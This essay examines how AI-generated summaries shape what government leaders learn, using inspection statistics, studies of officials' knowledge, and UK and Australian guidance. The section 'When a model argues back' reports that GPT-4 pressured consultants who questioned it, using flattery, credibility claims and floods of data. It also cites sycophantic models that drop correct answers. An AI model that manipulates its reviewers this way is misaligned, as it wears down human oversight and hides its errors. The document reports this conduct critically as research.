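A leader still has to know what to ask. A broad question, such as which bridges have untested parts, would reveal the Mill Lane bridge, but the minister would ask it only if they already suspected that incomplete tests were a problem.

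Skipping the middle levels also loses the corrections that people there make. The manager who phoned a hospital about its 20 percent infection rate found a misplaced decimal point. An assistant that reads the hospital's original report will pass the 20 percent figure on to the minister.

A theoretical model in *Aggregate Information and Organizational Structures* (Celik, Shin and Strausz, 2023) gives another reason for caution. When staff report directly to the leader, the leader may be tempted to manipulate the combined information, which makes it harder to use well. Reporting through a hierarchy leaves the leader with less control but makes better use of what the staff know. In the model, direct reporting is best when staff are unlikely to be efficient, and the hierarchy is best when they are likely to be.

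### What officials know without AI

The alternative to an imperfect assistant is often an official who has the facts badly wrong. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018) measured the size of such errors by comparing officials' answers with the census and other official data. In 2016, interviewers asked 1,831 Ethiopian officials in 382 organizations about the districts they served, including how many people lived there and how many children were enrolled in primary school.

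Rogger and Somani found that 49 percent of the officials were off by at least half the true value. On questions in an official's own field, such as school enrollment for education officials, the share was 62 percent. In the journal version (2023), they put the overall share at over 50 percent. These figures exclude "don't know" answers, which officials gave to 23 percent of the questions.

Federal and regional officials also estimated the populations of a smaller, a medium-sized and a larger district in one region. Federal officials could choose the region they knew best. Only 18 percent of the estimates put the three districts in the right order, compared with about 17 percent for random guesses. If these officials tried to divide money equally per person, a district at the 75th percentile of their errors would get 30 percent too much.

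Some of the errors may lie in the official data. The education figures, for example, started as school reports, which officials at each tier of government processed and checked. District officials were a third of a standard deviation more accurate than central ones. Rogger and Somani attribute this to district officials' greater authority over local decisions, which gives them more reason to learn the facts. Within an office, managers knew no more than their staff.

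The correct figures weren't hard to get. The typical official said it took one day to obtain statistics from the relevant department. Yet only 12.8 percent named a database as their main source of information on local services, and far more relied on field visits and colleagues. An assistant that cuts the wait from a day to a few seconds will help officials who request statistics, but many of these officials didn't request them.

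The researchers therefore tried sending the facts without waiting for officials to ask. About two weeks before the interviews, a random selection of organizations received an official circular containing the figures the interviewers would ask about. The circular reduced officials' errors by 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations, after adjusting for rank, tier and other differences. If errors followed a bell curve, an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation would move an official from the 50th percentile for accuracy to about the 60th.

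In the organizations where managers tracked performance worst, the circular cut errors by 0.87 standard deviations, but it had no detectable effect from about the 60th percentile of management quality upward. Rogger and Somani think officials in the better-run organizations already knew what they needed. A simple comparison of all officials who did and didn't get the circular showed no benefit, so the average result depends on the statistical adjustments.

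The district data also showed no clear relationship between the accuracy of officials' knowledge and results such as school enrollment. An AI briefing might likewise correct a minister's figures without changing anything for the people the ministry serves.

### A second channel

Downs argued that top officials need redundant channels, even though they look inefficient, to check how much the official channel distorts information. Suppose a report of a cracked bearing has a 66 percent chance of reaching the minister through the ordinary chain and a 50 percent chance through a separate inspectorate. If the two fail independently, the minister hears nothing 17 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without the inspectorate.

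If the inspectors write their report from the division's brief, they add almost nothing, because the brief already leaves out the bearing. The same is true of a second AI assistant that reads the same brief as the first. The value of a second channel depends on how far back it separates from the first, and a leader can check this by asking which documents each one started from.

The cost of a second channel tends to grow. One of Downs's laws is that any attempt to control a complex organization tends to generate another organization. His examples were the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which oversaw other parts of the US government. An inspectorate with 500 staff needs its own managers, who shorten its findings before the minister sees them. Its inspectors can also come to share the interests of those they inspect, as many Soviet inspectors did.

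AI can make a second channel cheaper, since one analyst with an assistant can go through documents that once needed a whole office. This gives leaders a separate reading of the evidence, but the division's staff still wrote most of that evidence.

### Twenty visits to 200 sites

Suppose a ministry runs 200 sites, and 12 of them hide serious trouble behind reports that look normal. The ministry can afford 20 visits and draws the sites by lot, which leaves 180 unvisited. The chance that the first troubled site is among those is 180/200. If it is, 179 unvisited places remain among the other 199 sites, so the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on for all 12:

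chance of finding none = (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (169/189) ≈ 0.27

The visits therefore have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one troubled site.

| Sites visited at random | Chance of finding at least one of the 12 | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 43 | 95% | 2.6 |

Twenty visits are better at showing that the reports are unreliable than at finding every site that hides trouble, since on average they miss about 11 of the 12. If the visits uncover even one, the ministry should visit more sites. Finding none is weaker evidence, because that happens 27 percent of the time even when 12 sites hide trouble. If only one does, 20 visits have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

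These figures hold only if inspectors always recognize trouble when they visit a troubled site. If they notice it only 70 percent of the time, the chance of finding any falls from 73 to 59 percent. It falls further if sites know the date in advance, as Chinese communes did when they staged scenes for visiting leaders. The ministry also has to draw the sites itself from a complete list, because a deputy who can remove an awkward site from the list can protect it every year.

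Now suppose the minister sends the inspectors only where a report looks surprising. Among the 188 sites without hidden trouble, 25 have honestly reported delays or accidents. The inspectors visit the 20 most alarming of these and confirm that the reports are accurate. They find none of the 12 sites with hidden trouble, because the concealment makes their reports look normal.

This rule also gives staff a reason to smooth over problems, because honest reports of trouble bring inspections. The same incentive favors agreeable answers in Cheng and Reshidi's theory of sycophancy. Surprising reports still deserve visits, since sites that report trouble may need help. The ministry could split its 20 visits between the ten sites with the most alarming reports and ten chosen at random from the other 190. The random visits would still have a 49 percent chance of finding hidden trouble.

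Reading a random sample of source documents takes less time. If each site's report has ten pages and a page takes two minutes, someone can read 20 reports in six hours and 40 minutes, then compare them with the AI summary. This will show what the summary tends to drop, such as weight limits or the names of people who made a judgment. But it won't uncover the 12 troubled sites, because their own reports leave the trouble out.

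### Links, doubts and disagreements

A summary can also include a way to check it, the simplest being a link from each claim to the passage that supports it. In the UK, the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial that gave officials who decide asylum claims AI summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the trial technically simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result, and only 42 percent of those surveyed thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

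Links are most useful against invented or altered claims. A reader who clicks on "the bridge is safe until spring" can see that the contractor wrote "probably." But a link can only lead to something the summary mentions, so if no sentence hints at the four untested bearings, the reader has nothing to click on. Links also need to reach the earliest record. If the minister's page links to a division brief that also leaves out "probably," the minister may think two sources agree when the page has only repeated the brief's omission.

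A required list of doubts addresses omissions more directly. It might cover who disagreed, what nobody has tested and what would change the conclusion. Downs expected biased officials to choose policies that took too little account of uncertainty, especially when short of time. Officials in a hurry are also the most likely to skip an optional section on doubts, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

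A compulsory question may also get a junior person to state a warning they would otherwise only hint at. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK civil service guide, retells a story from a popular science book about a junior pilot who was too deferential to his captain. He hinted repeatedly that the plane was short of fuel but never used the word "emergency," and the plane crashed. A form with the question "Is this an emergency?" would have required him to answer yes or no. This is a single secondhand story, however, and a frightened subordinate could still have answered no.

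The list of doubts takes space from other findings. If a page has room for 20 points and the form reserves four for doubts, four findings must be cut. Staff may also fill the space with something safe, such as "costs remain subject to change," and after a few months readers will skip it. An AI assistant required to fill in a dissent box may produce a generic objection that nobody in the organization holds. To prevent this, each entry could name a person and a document. Even a good list may not be enough, since in the study by Lee and colleagues about a fifth of decisions still flipped after the model had instructions to keep context.

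A ministry could also have two different models summarize the same source and ask a reviewer to examine every point where the summaries differ. Suppose again that each model keeps 80 of 100 facts. If their omissions are unrelated, on average 32 facts will appear in only one summary, where the reviewer can find them, and four will be missing from both. If the models select facts in similar ways and both omit the same 15, only ten facts will appear in just one summary.

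The second case looks more reassuring because the reviewer has fewer disagreements to settle, but the summaries have lost almost four times as many facts with no sign that anything is missing. A ministry can estimate this hidden loss by reading a few sources in full. The method also costs twice as much to run and takes someone's time, and in the tests by Lee and colleagues, an audit of this kind did not clearly work better than asking for context.

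### Measurements that no level controls

Readers can check a report more easily against something its writers can't change. If a sensor on the Mill Lane bridge sent the position of each bearing straight to the minister's office, it would show movement of a millimeter a month, whatever the team wrote. Some independent measurements are produced for purposes other than checking reports, as grain prices were in China before the state closed private markets.

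Whoever maintains the instrument may control the measurement. A district that services the sensor can also switch it off or move it to an undamaged bearing. The ministry can send its own technicians instead, but it then has to pay and supervise them, and it may end up with the kind of second organization that Downs predicted.

A sensor also measures only one thing. Once staff know that the ministry watches the bearings, they may neglect the drains. And if an AI assistant handles the readings as part of the weekly brief, it may leave them out, so they should reach the leader separately from the summary they are meant to check.

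### When a model argues back

Many organizations rely mainly on a person to check what the AI wrote before anyone acts on it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of how this check can fail. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

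When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it. It first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If they pushed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the conclusion. After still more questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with more arguments and friendlier language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing."

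Some of these replies look cooperative. GPT-4 wrote "You are correct in your assessment" to one user, and its replies often described what "we" should do. Its apologies for errors described them as minor. Another reply blamed the user for not supplying any financial data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

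Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a reviewer may be persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer. In a ministry, this would most likely happen to a deputy with twelve briefings to approve before six o'clock, because each challenge brings another page to read and accepting the answer takes one click.

This evidence comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and current models may respond differently. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, or how often they accepted a wrong answer. When a model's answer is correct, a good analyst would defend it too.

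The finding seems to conflict with research on sycophancy, in which models often gave up correct answers as soon as a user objected. Both can be true, because models differ and so did the tasks. A question with one right answer gives a model less to argue about than a choice between brands. In either case, arguing with a model is a poor way for a reviewer to check whether it is right, because it may give in when it is right or hold firm when it is wrong.

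The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. For the Mill Lane bridge, this means opening the team's notes instead of asking the assistant whether it is sure. They also suggest requesting neutral, academic answers and running "judge agents," AI systems whose only task is to criticize another system's output. A judge agent would need access to the original documents, because with only the summary it could point out a contradiction but would have no information about the four bearings.

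Reviewers also need time, relevant expertise and enough authority to object, as Government Communications points out. Its guide cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, in which 90 percent of the judges' overrides increased bias. Bail decisions differ from summaries, and bias is only one kind of error, but the finding is a reason not to assume that human changes to a machine's proposal always improve the decision.

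### What staff write when leaders can search it

A channel that bypasses the summary works best while the people whose messages it reaches write freely. Suppose engineers at eight of the 12 troubled sites have told colleagues in a team chat that something is wrong. A minister whose assistant can search the chats could find all eight sites in a morning, far more than 20 random visits would find. Then one of the engineers has to explain a careless message to the minister's office, and word spreads. By the next year, the search finds only two of the sites, because engineers at the others now raise their doubts by phone or in the corridor.

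The minister may now be worse off than before the assistant was introduced. The team leaders who used to read those chats have also lost a source of information, and a search that finds few doubts looks reassuring. Random visits still have a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12 sites, because they don't depend on what anyone wrote.

No study has measured this effect of AI search, so it is an inference from how people behave when they are watched. Downs wrote that top officials fear thorough investigations by outsiders, and go to great lengths to avoid attracting them, because they know that much of what their organizations do makes little sense in terms of official goals. A junior engineer has less power than a top official but at least as much reason to avoid an investigation, and an assistant that can read every chat log makes a small investigation possible at any time.

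Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* hints at the same problem. It quotes a critic who says that AI meeting summaries "basically signal that nothing very important happened in that meeting." This may mean that people avoid saying important things when an AI is taking notes, or only that they switch it off for important meetings. Either way, a leader who searches the notes would be misled. The article also reports that many British civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones, which an official search would not cover.

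An organization could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what the leader's assistant can read and by not letting it read informal chats. The leader would lose some information at once but might keep more over time. The organization could also let the assistant report problems without names, though in a team of four the leader could easily guess who had complained.

### What governments tell their officials

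Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on human review. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) warns civil servants that AI systems are not guaranteed to be accurate, and requires people to validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. It also calls for tests before a tool is used, regular checks afterwards and a way for users to report problems.

More specific rules cover ministerial submissions, the papers in which officials advise ministers. In *Ministers*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Ian Murray (2026) described guidance on using AI to draft them. Officials must read the draft through and check that it is accurate and relevant to their work, and that all its sources are verified. This should catch an invented source or a wrong figure. An official could follow every step and still miss the untested bearings, because everything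 the draft did say would be accurate.

The UK Department for Education's *How we made AI responses easier to use and trust* describes how designers of a research service tested three versions of a notice for its AI summaries. The notice says that source documents contain important context and limitations, and that users should check the original research before making decisions. Many users may not do so, since people use summaries to avoid reading the originals.

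Australia's Department of Finance also tells staff when to disclose that they used AI. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* reports that the rules date from March and April 2026 and that the department released them under freedom of information law. Staff don't have to disclose AI use for routine drafting or summarizing if a staff member has reviewed and approved the result. They must disclose it if AI-generated content significantly influences decisions, including policy and advice.

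One summary can fall under both rules. An official might use AI to condense 40 routine site reports in March, review the result and not disclose the use of AI. If the minister uses that summary in June to choose which site to close, AI has significantly influenced the decision, but the official had no way of knowing this in March. A short label on every AI summary would avoid the problem, though readers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything.

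In the trial of asylum summaries, specialists reviewed every summary before officials saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Of those who used the rest, 23 percent were not fully confident in the information. The Home Office found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, and the officials it interviewed didn't think the summaries had influenced them. But people are poor judges of such influence, as when analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated an AI's arguments as their own.

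The tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. When a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials, the minister Alex Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum*, a written answer, that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted in support of it. He didn't say in that answer whether specialists would continue to check each summary before officials received it.

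*Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, covers this tool and a related one that searches policy documents. The group accepts that AI may reduce costs but insists that savings should never justify weaker legal protections.

Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a reduction of 32 percent, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to about 49. Some of that may be time they no longer spent reminding themselves of a case they had already read. But if part of it came from reading the transcript less closely, the tool was saving time by weakening the check that was supposed to catch its mistakes. If summaries were still faulty as often as in the trial and nobody removed the faulty ones first, officials would receive about 90 of them in every 1,000 cases.
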